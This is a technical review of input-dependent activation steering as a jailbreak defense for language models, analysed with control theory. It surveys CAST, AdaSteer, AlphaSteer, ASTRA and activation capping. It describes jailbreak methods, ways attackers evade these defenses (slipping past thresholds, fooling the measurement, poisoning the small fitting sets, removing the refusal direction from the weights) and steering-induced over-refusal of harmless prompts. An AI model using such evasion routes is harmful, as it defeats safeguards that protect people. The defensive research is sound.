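# Input-dependent activation steering as a safety defense: stability and failure modes

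## Activations, steering vectors and feedback control

Activation steering changes a large language model's behavior by altering its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining it. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but some users write jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model comply anyway. Several research groups have proposed steering as a defense, in which software checks the activations as the model processes a request and, where they resemble those that harmful requests produce, pushes them toward the pattern that accompanies refusal. In input-dependent steering, the software computes the strength or the direction of that push from the request. Because the software acts on what it measures, it is a controller, and engineers have about a century of theory on when controllers work and when they make matters worse.

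### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in that model). Each layer adds something to the vector and hands on the sum. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer on token i as two additions:

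x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attn is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token at a time. The running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

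Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, compress all this into

x(k+1) = f_k(x(k))

where x(k) holds the activations at the start of layer k and f_k is everything layer k does to them. Control theorists write any system that evolves in steps this way, so their tools at least have something to grip.

### A direction for refusal, and what a constant push does

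To find a steering vector, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the last few tokens before the answer begins. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

v = (mean activation over harmful instructions) − (mean activation over harmless instructions)

This difference in means gives one candidate vector for every layer and token position. They tested the candidates on a smaller held-out set and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best caused refusal when added, with little other change in behavior. The result is a refusal direction, along which activations differ between refused and answered requests.

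The difference-of-means recipe is still in use, with variations that matter more than they seem to. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts the prompts by whether the model refused them, whereas Arditi and colleagues sorted them by whether they were harmful. A successful jailbreak is a harmful prompt that the model did not refuse, so the two methods put it in opposite groups. Nguyen and colleagues reverse the subtraction, taking harmless minus harmful, because their worked example is removing refusal. Instead of taking a difference of means, *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) pools the centered activations from both sets of examples and uses the direction along which they vary most.

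Steering then adds the vector to an activation h:

h' = h + λv

The number λ sets the strength of the push, and constant steering uses the same λ for every input. Given the definition of v, setting λ = 1 moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one. Every request moves by the same amount, so harmful and harmless requests stay as far apart as before. A push large enough to make the model refuse borderline harmful requests will therefore make it refuse many harmless ones too. Arditi and colleagues observed refusals of harmless requests in 13 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With the vector added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

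Lee and colleagues measured how constant steering affects refusals in seven models, using 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Without steering, none of the models refused more than 5.2% of the harmless prompts. With constant steering, they refused between 46% and 98.6%. In the smallest model, Qwen 1.5 1.8B, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 46% to 100%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0% to 96.4%. The trade-off was far worse in the 32-billion-parameter version, where refusals of harmful prompts rose only from 81% to 84%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3% to 81%.

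A better vector does not seem to prevent false refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed eleven directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests with missing information and tasks the model cannot perform. The directions differ considerably, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 between two of them, where 1 would mean identical. Yet whichever direction they used, raising the strength increased refusals of harmful and benign prompts together. At the strength they report for Gemma 2 9B, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of both. They built the test set so that the unsteered model wrongly refuses half the benign prompts, which makes it harsher than ordinary traffic, so the absolute rates do not carry over to normal use. But the parallel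 rise suggests that the false refusals come from keeping λ constant, and the natural remedy is to let λ depend on the input.

### The vocabulary of control

Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* introduces the field with household thermostats, then works through a car's cruise control. The plant is the thing being controlled, here the engine and car. Its state is what one must know about it now to predict what it will do next, here just the speed. The setpoint is the desired speed, 65 mph. A speedometer provides the measurement, the controller sets the throttle, and hills are the disturbance.

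In the simplified car, each degree of throttle is worth 10 mph and each percent of uphill grade costs 5 mph. An open-loop controller ignores the speedometer and holds the throttle at 6.5 degrees. That gives exactly 65 mph on the flat and 60 mph on a 1% grade. A feedback controller sets the throttle from the error, the gap between desired and measured speed:

throttle = gain × (65 − measured speed)

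With a gain of 10 degrees per mph, the car climbs the same hill at 64.3 mph. The effect of the hill has shrunk by a factor of 101. But the car now runs about 0.6 mph slow even on the flat, because this controller opens the throttle only when there is an error. Engineers call such a controller proportional and the leftover gap a steady-state error. Raising the gain narrows the gap, but a real car takes time to respond, and with too much gain the corrections can increase the error or set off growing oscillations. The textbook's example of a loop with too much gain is the squeal of a public-address system.

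A feedforward controller measures the hill itself and opens the throttle another half degree per percent of grade before the car slows. In the simplified car, this cancels the hill's effect perfectly. If the car is towing a trailer, half a degree is too little, and the controller has no speed reading with which to correct the throttle. As IEEE's *Feedforward systems* explains, performance then depends entirely on the accuracy of the model or of the disturbance measurement. But lecture slides on process control from UC Santa Barbara note that feedback is infeasible when the controlled variable can't be measured while the process runs. A steering defense is in a similar position, because the harmfulness of an answer is hard to measure before the answer exists.

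| Term | Cruise control | Steered language model |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | engine and car | the language model, with its weights fixed |
| State | speed | the activations |
| Setpoint | 65 mph | activations typical of refusal for a harmful request, unchanged activations for a harmless one |
| Measurement | speedometer reading | a number computed from activations, such as their alignment with the refusal direction |
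| Control input | throttle angle | the added vector λv |
| Gain | degrees of throttle per mph of error | increase in λ per unit of measured error |
| Disturbance | hills | wording and context that move the activations in ways the designer did not allow for, including an attacker's wording |
| Feedback | throttle responds to speed | λ responds to activations that earlier pushes have already changed |
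| Feedforward | throttle responds to the grade | λ responds to the prompt's activations before any push |

The comparison works less well for the setpoint. A driver chooses 65 mph independently of the speedometer reading. In a steered model, the right target depends on whether the request is harmful, which the defense has to infer from the activations. The same measurement therefore determines both the target and the distance from it, and if it is wrong, the controller will hold the model precisely at the wrong target. In a story from Pearson, a new worker in a nitroglycerin factory was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees, and his supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap. A jailbreak that lowers the measured harmfulness of a request without changing its content tampers with a steering defense's measurement in much the same way.

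A defense's name may not make clear whether it uses feedback or feedforward. The conditional method of Lee and colleagues is feedforward, because it checks the prompt once, in the first pass through the layers, and if the check succeeds, it steers at every later token. Nguyen and colleagues describe ordinary steering as proportional feedback, treating layers as time steps. But the error in their equations is an average over the fitting prompts, which the developer computes in advance. When they apply the result by simple addition, every request at run time gets the same vectors, so the method uses feedback only during fitting.

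### Stability, with and without disturbances

A system is stable, roughly, if it stays near its resting point after a small nudge and then returns to it. Cruise control on a flat road is stable if the car returns to its usual speed after a bump. This definition doesn't cover repeated bumps, which are the relevant case for a defense under attack.

Input-to-state stability covers it: bounded disturbances produce only bounded errors. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, expresses this as an inequality. With x(t) for the error at time t and w for the disturbance, it reads

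|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |w| so far)

The β term is the effect of the starting error and fades to zero with time. The γ term grows with the largest disturbance and is zero when there is none. Ordinary stability does not imply this property. One of Sontag's counterexamples is a system whose error x changes at the rate −arctan(x) + w, where w is the disturbance. Without a disturbance, the error returns to zero from any starting point. But arctan never exceeds about 1.57, so a steady disturbance of 2 makes the error grow without limit.

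The definition requires only that some function γ exist. Sontag says explicitly that the theory addresses such qualitative questions, not the exact size of the gains. For a safety defense, the size matters, because the model may still be jailbroken with a bounded error if a modest change of wording can move the activations from refusal to compliance.

### Two axes: layers and tokens

For a language model, "time" in these definitions can mean progress through the layers or through the sequence of tokens. Along the layer axis, activations pass through a fixed number of layers, 24 in the smallest model that Lee and colleagues tested and 63 in the largest. The prompt enters at the first layer, and the user cannot add anything until the pass is over. Along the token axis, the model makes one pass through all its layers for each token it writes. An answer may run to thousands of tokens, and in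 a conversation the user adds text at every turn, so an attacker can see the effect of one message before choosing the next.

Nguyen and colleagues analyze steering across layers and note that earlier control-theoretic work on language models had mostly looked at token-by-token generation. A theorem about one does not automatically hold for the other. Suppose an error grows by 10% at each step. Over 32 layers it grows by a factor of about 21, which may or may not be tolerable, but over a thousand tokens it would become far larger than everything else. A guarantee about what happens eventually is also much more useful for a long conversation than for a stack of 32 layers.

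The axes are also coupled. Steering one token's activation affects later tokens through attention, which uses the activations of earlier tokens. It can also change which token the model generates, and that token then becomes part of the input to every later pass.

### What the attacker can reach

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful behavior, and the defense success rate is one minus it. Neither figure means much until one knows what the attacker was able to do. Five levels of access cover most cases:

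- Sending prompts only. The attacker sees the replies and can try again, so the number of attempts, or budget, matters.
- Knowing the defense. The attacker still only sends prompts, but knows what the defense measures and how it sets its strength.
- Computing gradients through the defended model. A gradient gives the change in the model's output for a small change in its input, and it turns guesswork into systematic search. This requires the weights of the model or of a close copy.
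- Editing activations. The attacker changes the model's internal numbers directly and needs no clever prompt.
- Supplying fitting data. The attacker contributes some of the examples from which the developer computes the steering vector or its thresholds.

Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction by editing models' weights, which they prove is equivalent to removing it from the activations on every pass. They tested the edited models on the 159 harmful behaviors in HarmBench. On Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate was 22.6% with the default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 79.9% without it. Anyone who can edit the weights can also drop the system prompt, so the higher figure better reflects what such an attacker could achieve. On Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference, with success rates of 79.2% with it and 74.8% without it.

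No steering defense can stop someone who runs the model on their own machine, because they can delete the steering code. Such defenses make sense for a model that a company hosts, where outsiders send prompts. Even there, gradient-based attacks are a realistic worry if the hosted model is a steered version of a public one, because an attacker can develop them on the public copy. An attacker could also tamper with the data used to fit the defense, and these datasets are small. Joad and colleagues estimate each mean from 32 prompts, so replacing one prompt moves that mean by 1/32 of the difference between the old and new activations.

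### Three meanings of "adaptive"

In control engineering, adaptive control means that the controller updates its own parameters during operation. An adaptive cruise control in this sense would notice the trailer, in effect, by re-estimating on the road how many mph a degree of throttle is worth. (Such estimates need sufficiently varied driving, a condition that engineers call persistent excitation.)

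Work on steering defenses often uses "adaptive" in a weaker sense than control theory does, to mean that the steering strength varies with the input. The rule that sets the strength from a measurement usually stays fixed after the developer fits it. A control engineer would call this gain scheduling, which has a different stability theory from adaptive control, so "input-dependent" is the safer term.

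In security research, an adaptive attack is one designed or optimized with knowledge of the defense. The attack doesn't have to change while it runs, so a single fixed prompt can qualify. A high defense success rate against jailbreaks that predate the defense therefore doesn't show how well the defense resists adaptive attacks, even if the defense itself adapts to its input.

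## How steering defenses set their strength

A constant push moves harmful and harmless requests by the same amount, so later defenses compute the strength of the push from the activations themselves. The main published designs fit one formula:

h' = h + λ(h)v

The developer fixes the direction v in advance, and software computes the strength λ(h) while the model runs. Depending on the design, λ(h) is a switch, a clamp or a straight line. Designs also differ in where the software reads h, which determines whether the defense uses feedback or feedforward.

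### A switch and a clamp

The conditional method of Lee and colleagues, which they call CAST, allows λ only two values, zero and a constant α. To choose between them, the software reads the prompt's activation h at one layer and compares it with a condition vector c, which they computed from 4,050 harmful prompts, mostly machine-written, and as many harmless ones. The score is the cosine similarity between h and its own projection onto c, which simplifies to

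score = |h·c| / (|h| |c|)

if one leaves out a tanh function that they apply to the projection in practice. Because of the absolute value, the score shows how closely h lines up with c but not whether it points along c or against it. That may be why the comparison runs in different directions in different models. In Hermes 2 Pro, steering starts if the score at layer 7 is below 0.048, and in Qwen 1.5 1.8B it starts if the score at layer 8 is above 0.031. A grid search picks the layer, threshold and comparison that best separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

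If the prompt meets the condition, the software adds α times a refusal vector at a block of later layers for every token of the answer. In Qwen 1.5 1.8B, the block runs from layer 10 to layer 20 and α is 4. Lee and colleagues chose these settings by hand, and α ranges from 1.1 to 26 across their seven models. Constant steering made these models refuse at least 46% of harmless prompts. When steering was applied only to prompts that met the condition, the models refused 1.8% to 6.8% of harmless prompts and still refused 70% to 91% of harmful ones. The tests included no jailbreak attacks.

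Activation capping replaces the switch with a clamp, and it works along a different direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, among them a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They subtracted the average activation in those roles from the average activation when the model answers as itself. The projection of an activation onto this difference, the Assistant Axis, shows how close the model is to its default persona. Some jailbreaks work by drawing a model into the role of an unscrupulous character, and capping counters them by keeping the projection from falling too low. If a is a vector of length 1 along the axis and τ is the floor, the rule amounts to

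h' = h + max(τ − h·a, 0)a

Steering changes the activation only when its projection is below the floor τ, and then adds just enough to raise the projection to τ. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their calibration responses, so a quarter of those projections were below the floor. They apply the floor at several neighboring layers at once, from 46 to 53 in Qwen3 32B.

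The two rules treat the same input differently. Suppose both measure an input's position along one axis, where lower means more suspicious, and both push along that axis. To use invented numbers, the switch adds 4 to any position below 0, while the clamp raises any position below 0 to 0.

| Position before | Switch adds | Position after | Clamp adds | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
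| −0.1 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −6 | 4 | −2 | 6 | 0 |

The inputs at 0.1 and −0.1 are almost identical, but the switch leaves them 3.8 apart. A harmless request just over the threshold gets the full push, and an attacker who can move a harmful request just back across it avoids the push. The push is also too small for the input at −6. The clamp has neither problem, but it only brings an activation to the edge of the normal range. If the model starts refusing at a position of 1, no clamped input will get there, so the clamp's effectiveness depends on where the developer sets the floor.

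### Where to put the zero

ASTRA is a defense for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, designed it mainly against images whose pixels an attacker has optimized to cause a jailbreak. They made 16 such images, estimated which parts of each contributed most to the jailbreak, and compared the model's activations with and without those parts. The average difference is a vector v that points toward harmful answers, so this defense subtracts it:

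h' = h − α · max(cos(h − h₀, v) · |h|, 0) · v/|v|

Like the clamp, the rule is one-sided. If the activation has no component in the harmful direction, the maximum is zero and nothing changes.

The rule measures activations from h₀, the average activation over many ordinary queries, because activations cluster far from the origin. Suppose, in a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, that v points straight up, the cluster is centered at (100, 20), a benign activation is at (100, 17), and an adversarial one is at (100, 25). Their cosines with v are 0.17 and 0.24 when measured from the origin, so an uncalibrated rule would push both. The cosines are −1 and 1 when measured from the center, so the calibrated rule pushes only the adversarial activation.

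The example also shows how sensitive the rule is to α. Subtracting 5 would remove the adversarial activation's excess, but the formula multiplies the cosine by |h|, which is about 103, so with α = 1 it would subtract 103. A clamp calculates the size of its correction from the geometry, whereas ASTRA's developer has to set it by tuning α on validation data.

Calibration made a large difference. On Qwen2-VL, with the smallest of four sizes of image perturbation, attacks succeeded 67% of the time against the undefended model, 50% against ASTRA without h₀, and 6% against ASTRA with h₀.

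Capping also needs a reference point, which usually comes from English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the Assistant Axis of Qwen3 32B separately in 31 languages and checked where the model's default answers fall relative to a floor calibrated on English. The default state lay above the floor in English and below it in the other 30 languages, generally further below for languages with less text on the web. An English cap would therefore steer the model even during normal conversation in Swahili or Spanish.

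How much harm that would do is unknown, because Yoo and colleagues worked from projections and did not run the cap. The axis also varies between languages, with a cosine similarity to the English axis of 0.91 in Spanish and 0.38 in Swahili, but this variation seems to matter less. When they steered by a constant amount against a role-play jailbreak in nine languages, the share of harmful requests that the model helped with fell from 51% to 23% at the strongest setting. The English axis worked about as well as each language's own.

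### Strengths on a straight line

A clamp pushes harder on activations that have strayed further, and so does AdaSteer, though its slope comes from experiments on refusal. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, noticed that jailbreaks differ in how far they move a prompt away from refusal, and that the push needed to restore refusal grows almost linearly with that distance. They define a rejection direction, d_RD, as the mean activation of harmful prompts that the model refused minus the mean activation μ of harmful prompts that it answered. The position of a new prompt along this direction sets the strength:

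pos_RD = (h − μ)·d_RD

λ_r = w_r·pos_RD + b_r

Here h is the activation of the prompt's last token at one chosen layer. To find w_r and b_r, the researchers took harmful prompts that the model answers, steered it at various strengths, recorded which strength made it refuse each prompt, and fitted a line to the results.

With invented values of w_r = −0.05 and b_r = 0.1, a prompt at position −2 gets a strength of 0.2 and a prompt at −6 gets 0.4. The strength is zero at position 2 and negative above it, so the software would steer the model away from refusal for prompts above 2.

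The fitted rules are not fully linear, because Zhao and colleagues set upper and lower limits on λ_r to keep the model from producing garbage. In Llama 3.1 8B, w_r is −0.02, b_r is −1.2, and the limits are 0.08 and 0.22. The strength therefore varies only for positions between −64 and −71, and stays at 0.08 above that range and 0.22 below it. Among prompts that the unsteered model answers, harmless ones average between −41 and −51, and six of the seven kinds of jailbreak they tested average between −64 and −75. In this model, then, the rule works much like a switch between a low and a high strength. The low strength still pushes harmless prompts toward refusal at every layer.

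A second coefficient cancels that push for harmless prompts:

λ_c = w_c·pos_HD + b_c

The position pos_HD is measured in the same way along a harmfulness direction, d_HD, which runs from the mean of answered harmful prompts to the mean of answered harmless ones. (Despite the name, a higher position means less harmful.) The full rule is

h' = h + λ_r·v_RD + λ_c·v_HD

where v_RD is simply d_RD. One might expect v_HD to be d_HD, but the published formula is

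v_HD = d_RD(d_RD·d_HD)

The part in parentheses is a single number, so at each layer v_HD is a multiple of d_RD, and both coefficients move the activations along the same line. AdaSteer therefore takes two measurements but has, in effect, one control input per layer.

The second measurement is still essential. Removing it reduced Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmless prompts that sound alarming from 98% to 74%, and barely changed its defense against jailbreaks. The measurement also distinguishes harmless prompts from GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for text that makes a model comply. GCG prompts average −26 along the rejection direction, closer to refusal than harmless prompts, so they get the same minimal λ_r of 0.08. The two differ in λ_c, which averages 0.01 for GCG and between 0.22 and 0.32 for harmless prompts. An attack that also looked harmless along d_HD would be steered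 like a harmless prompt.

AdaSteer needs little data. It computes its directions from harmful prompts that the model answered (15 for Llama, 13 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 5 for Gemma 2 9B), along with equal numbers of refused prompts and harmless ones. It then runs a grid search on a separate validation set.

AlphaSteer uses far more data and tries to guarantee that harmless prompts get no push at all. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the position and the line with a matrix Δ:

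h' = h + λΔh

The goal is for Δh to be zero for benign activations and equal to a refusal vector r for malicious ones. To meet the benign condition, the method uses activations from about 14,000 benign prompts to find the null space, the set of directions in which these activations have no component. If Δ responds only to those directions, Δh is zero for every benign prompt in the collection.

An exact version of this would fail because 14,000 benign activations in 4,096 dimensions will normally have some component in every direction. Sheng and colleagues therefore rank the directions by how much benign activity they contain and treat the lowest 60% as if they contained none. A matrix P keeps the part of an activation that lies in those directions and discards the rest. The guarantee is then only approximate, and benign prompts get a small push instead of none.

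For the malicious half, they set Δ = MP and choose M by regularized least squares, so that Δ maps the activations of 2,000 malicious prompts as nearly as possible onto r. With those activations as the columns of H, and R as a matrix whose columns are all copies of r, the solution is

M = R(PH)ᵀ(PHHᵀPᵀ + cPPᵀ)⁺

where c is a constant that discourages large matrices and ⁺ denotes a generalized inverse.

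This looks much more flexible than AdaSteer, since a matrix could in principle push each input in a direction of its own. But every column of R is the same vector, and from that it follows that Δ = ruᵀ for some fixed vector u. The rule therefore reduces to

h' = h + λ(u·h)r

AlphaSteer always pushes along r, and only the strength varies. The strength is again linear, but this time it is proportional to the reading u·h and has no upper or lower limit. The fitting makes u·h close to 1 for malicious prompts and close to 0 for benign ones. An input with a reading of 2 gets twice the push of an input with a reading of 1, an input with a reading of −1 is pushed away from refusal, and a harmful request with a reading of 0 gets no push.

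### Before or after the push

The published equations and descriptions show which of these defenses measure activations that they have already altered, although an implementation could depart from them.

| Defense | What it reads | What sets the strength | Where it pushes | Does the reading include its own earlier pushes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | the prompt, at one layer | a threshold | later layers, for the whole answer | No |
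| AdaSteer | the prompt's last token, at two layers | two lines with limits | all layers and tokens | No |
| AlphaSteer | the activation at each steered layer | a line through zero | several middle layers | Yes, from the second steered layer on |
| ASTRA | each generated token, at one layer | the component in the harmful direction | the same layer | Only through the text |
| Activation capping | the activation at each capped layer | the shortfall below the floor | the same layers | Yes, from the second capped layer on |

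CAST checks the prompt once. This check happens before any steering because, in all seven models, CAST reads an earlier layer than those it steers.

In AdaSteer, Zhao and colleagues compute both coefficients from the prompt and then steer at every layer. In Llama, the coefficients depend on readings from layers 8 and 13, so an unsteered pass must reach layer 13 before the steering strength at layer 1 can be set. The strengths are therefore based on how the model processes the prompt without steering, and the rule does not correct them if they turn out to be too weak.

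AlphaSteer applies its equation separately at each steered layer. At the first, it computes the push from an unsteered activation, but at each later one the activation already contains the earlier pushes. These may make the later pushes larger or smaller. The least-squares problem has no term for this interaction, so the fit does not control its effect.

Capping has the same structure, but its feedback should usually be corrective. If the cap at layer 46 has raised the projection and the axis at layer 47 points roughly the same way, the shortfall at layer 47 is smaller, so the cap there pushes less.

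ASTRA is unusual because it is feedforward within a pass but has a feedback loop through the generated text. It steers a single layer, and a new token's activation at that layer depends on earlier tokens only through the layers below, which the steering has not changed. Steering can therefore affect the activations ASTRA later measures only by changing which words the model writes.

### Results against standard attacks

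Zhao and colleagues tested AdaSteer against seven jailbreak methods, each applied to harmful requests from a public benchmark. The methods were GCG; AIM, a fixed role-play prompt; AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves prompts; Jailbroken and Cipher, which encode or encipher the request; translation into languages with little training data; and ReNeLLM, which disguises the request as a task such as editing code. Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer against the same methods, but replaced translation with PAIR, in which one language model refines prompts against another. Both groups also tested their own versions of CAST. The table gives average defense success rates over each group's seven attacks.

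| Model | Tested by | No defense | CAST | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zhao and colleagues | 38% | 63% | 92% (AdaSteer) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Zhao and colleagues | 41% | 42% | 92% (AdaSteer) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Zhao and colleagues | 30% | 34% | 86% (AdaSteer) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sheng and colleagues | 48% | 81% | 92% (AlphaSteer) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sheng and colleagues | 21% | 67% | 97% (AlphaSteer) |
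| Gemma 2 9B | Sheng and colleagues | 25% | 73% | 98% (AlphaSteer) |

The 38% figure for undefended Llama seems to be an error, since the seven individual scores Zhao and colleagues report average 45%. If so, AdaSteer's gain on that model is about 47 points instead of 54, which is still large.

Zhao and colleagues found that CAST stopped none of the Cipher attacks on any of the three models, while Sheng and colleagues found that it stopped 67%, 33% and 80% of them. Even without a defense, Qwen resisted AIM 92% of the time in one study and 25% in the other. The attack prompts, the settings or the grading must differ considerably, so the table can't be used to rank AlphaSteer above AdaSteer. It does show that both do better than CAST under the conditions their own designers chose. Zhao and colleagues say CAST is weak because it is designed to separate plainly worded harmful prompts from harmless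 ones, and jailbreaks imitate harmless ones.

Averages also hide a case in which steering made the model stop fewer attacks. Gemma stopped 90% of GCG attacks undefended and 86% with AdaSteer. With the rejection push alone, and no harmfulness coefficient, it stopped 60%, so pushing a model harder toward refusal does not always make it refuse more often.

Both new methods did little harm to ordinary use. With AdaSteer, compliance with harmless but alarming prompts rose from 94% to 98% in Llama and from 86% to 93% in Gemma, but fell from 95% to 91% in Qwen. AlphaSteer lowered compliance on a similar test by one to three points and kept math scores within three points of the originals. When Sheng and colleagues added the same refusal vector r at constant strength, Llama stopped every attack but complied with only 4% of the harmless prompts, so nearly all of AlphaSteer's usefulness comes from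 varying the strength.

CAST had a worse side effect in Sheng and colleagues' tests, where all three models scored zero on mathematics. The researchers think CAST's condition mistook the problems for malicious prompts. Lee and colleagues took their harmless examples from a set of general instructions, and a threshold that separates those from harmful prompts may be unreliable on kinds of text that neither set contains.

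These defenses all take little compute. Lee and colleagues could reproduce most of their CAST experiments within an hour. Fitting AlphaSteer to Llama took 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes to fine-tune the model to refuse using the same data. ASTRA adds about half a millisecond to the 27 milliseconds Qwen2-VL takes per token.

Lu and colleagues report that capping reduces harmful or bizarre responses, both under role-play jailbreaks and in conversations where the model drifts out of its usual persona. They report no loss of capability.

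### Attacks that take the defense into account

The scores above are not results under adaptive attack, even though GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR all optimize their prompts. Zhao and colleagues generated their attack prompts with a public toolkit and report no attack optimized against the steered model. The main AlphaSteer results also come from the standard versions of the attacks.

In the standard test of ASTRA, Wang and colleagues optimized images against the undefended model and then switched the defense on. Attacks succeeded 5% to 18% of the time on Qwen2-VL, depending on the size of the perturbation, and 9% to 15% of the time on MiniGPT-4. The steering vectors also helped against other kinds of attack. Although they were derived from images, they reduced the success rate of text-only GCG attacks on Qwen2-VL from 82% to 31%.

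In the harder test, the attacker had the model's weights, v, h₀ and α, and optimized 30 images against the defended model. On MiniGPT-4, the attack success rate rose only to between 14% and 25%, compared with 45% to 54% without the defense. On LLaVA-v1.5 it was 30% to 35%, compared with 52% to 56% undefended. On Qwen2-VL, however, it reached 58% to 69%, compared with 67% to 76% undefended. Wang and colleagues conclude that ASTRA provides robust protection in most cases. That is hard to accept for Qwen2-VL, where the defense lowered the success rate by only 7 to 13 percentage points once the attacker knew about it.

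## Scheduled gains and self-adjusting controllers: which theory applies

When Wang and colleagues let the attacker optimize images against ASTRA itself, the defense's vector, reference point and strength setting stayed the same throughout. The other steering defenses described so far also use a rule that a developer fits once and software applies to every input. None of these defenses is adaptive in the control engineer's sense, although Zhao and colleagues describe AdaSteer as "dynamically adapting to emerging attack strategies".

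### A frozen rule and a self-adjusting one

AdaSteer sets its main coefficient by

λ_r = w_r·pos_RD + b_r

The position pos_RD varies from prompt to prompt, but w_r and b_r are constants that Zhao and colleagues tuned on a small development set of jailbreaks. A new kind of jailbreak therefore gets the strength that the same linear function assigns to its position.

Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University, give a small example of a controller that does adapt. The plant is

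dy/dt = −ay + bu

where y is the output, such as a car's speed, u is the control input, and a and b are constants that the designer does not know. The designer wants y to follow the output y_m of a reference model, which responds to a command u_c in the desired way:

dy_m/dt = −a_m·y_m + b_m·u_c

The controller applies u = θ₁u_c − θ₂y. While it runs, it also updates θ₁ and θ₂ from the error e = y − y_m:

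dθ₁/dt = −γ·u_c·e

dθ₂/dt = γ·y·e

The constant γ sets the speed of the updates. With the values a = 1, b = 0.5 and a_m = b_m = 2, which the slides use in a simulation, the ideal settings are θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 2. If the car then picks up a trailer that halves b, a controller fixed at these settings settles at two-thirds of the commanded speed. The self-adjusting controller responds to the shortfall by raising θ₁ and lowering θ₂ until the car is back at the commanded speed.

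The slides prove that this works by combining the error and the distance of both settings from their ideal values into one quantity:

V = ½[e² + (bθ₁ − b_m)²/(bγ) + (bθ₂ + a − a_m)²/(bγ)]

Under the update rules, V changes at the rate −a_m·e², so it never increases, and neither the error nor the settings can grow without bound. This proof holds only for a plant of exactly this form, with b positive and no outside disturbance. Self-adjusting controllers can become unstable when the real plant differs from the assumed one.

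AdaSteer has no counterpart to the two update equations. It gives the same prompt the same strength regardless of how many attacks came before, whereas the self-adjusting controller's settings depend on everything that has happened since it was switched on. Fitting AdaSteer is closer to what Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, calls auto-tuning. In one version, engineers run an adaptive controller until it performs well, then turn off the adaptation and keep the settings fixed.

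A gain schedule is a fixed rule that sets the response from a measurement. Activation capping is a simple example, which multiplies the shortfall by 1 below the floor and by 0 above it. AdaSteer's schedule has one slope between its limits and zero slope beyond them. When a defense measures the same activation it steers, the two steps together are also a fixed function of that activation, which control engineers call nonlinear state feedback. Under either name, the controller cannot correct an inaccurate schedule during operation, a drawback that GlobalSpec's textbook chapter *Gain Scheduling* describes.

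### What can change after deployment

In the simplest designs, such as constant steering and PID steering, the developer computes the whole push in advance. In PID steering, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, the push combines the current error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in the error. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) calls this method effectively open-loop because the developer computes those errors in advance.

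Skifstad and colleagues also built a PID controller that reads live activations, and they compared it with the precomputed controller at preventing toxic text. In Qwen 2.5 14B, 3.3% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.5% with precomputed steering and 0.6% with live steering. In Gemma 2 2B, the two controllers did about equally well, at 0.9% and 0.8%. They also have different targets, so live measurement may not explain the whole difference in Qwen.

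Most steering defenses compute the push live but by a fixed rule. Skifstad and colleagues' own method, A-LQR, works this way too. At each layer k it pushes the activation z_k toward a target reading β*_k along a direction v_k:

u_k = (β*_k − v_k·z_k)K_k v_k

The developer computes the gain matrix K_k in advance from linear approximations of the layers. Skifstad and colleagues reuse the same gains for every prompt because these approximations were similar across prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity reached about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle ones. Since K_k and v_k are both fixed, A-LQR pushes along a fixed direction at each layer and varies only the strength, like the defenses in the previous section.

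A controller can have memory without being adaptive. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies live PID control to models that operate robots. The controller's running sum of errors carries information from one moment to the next, but the gains on its three terms never change.

Few defenses update themselves after deployment, and the published examples retrain a detector or a model instead of a steering rule. The most complete is TIM (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Test-Time Immunization*). A detector checks a middle layer of the model for signs that the answer is a successful jailbreak. If it finds them, the software stores the request with a refusal as the correct answer and fine-tunes a small add-on to the later layers. This fine-tuning does not alter the detector's input, because the detector reads a layer before those that change.

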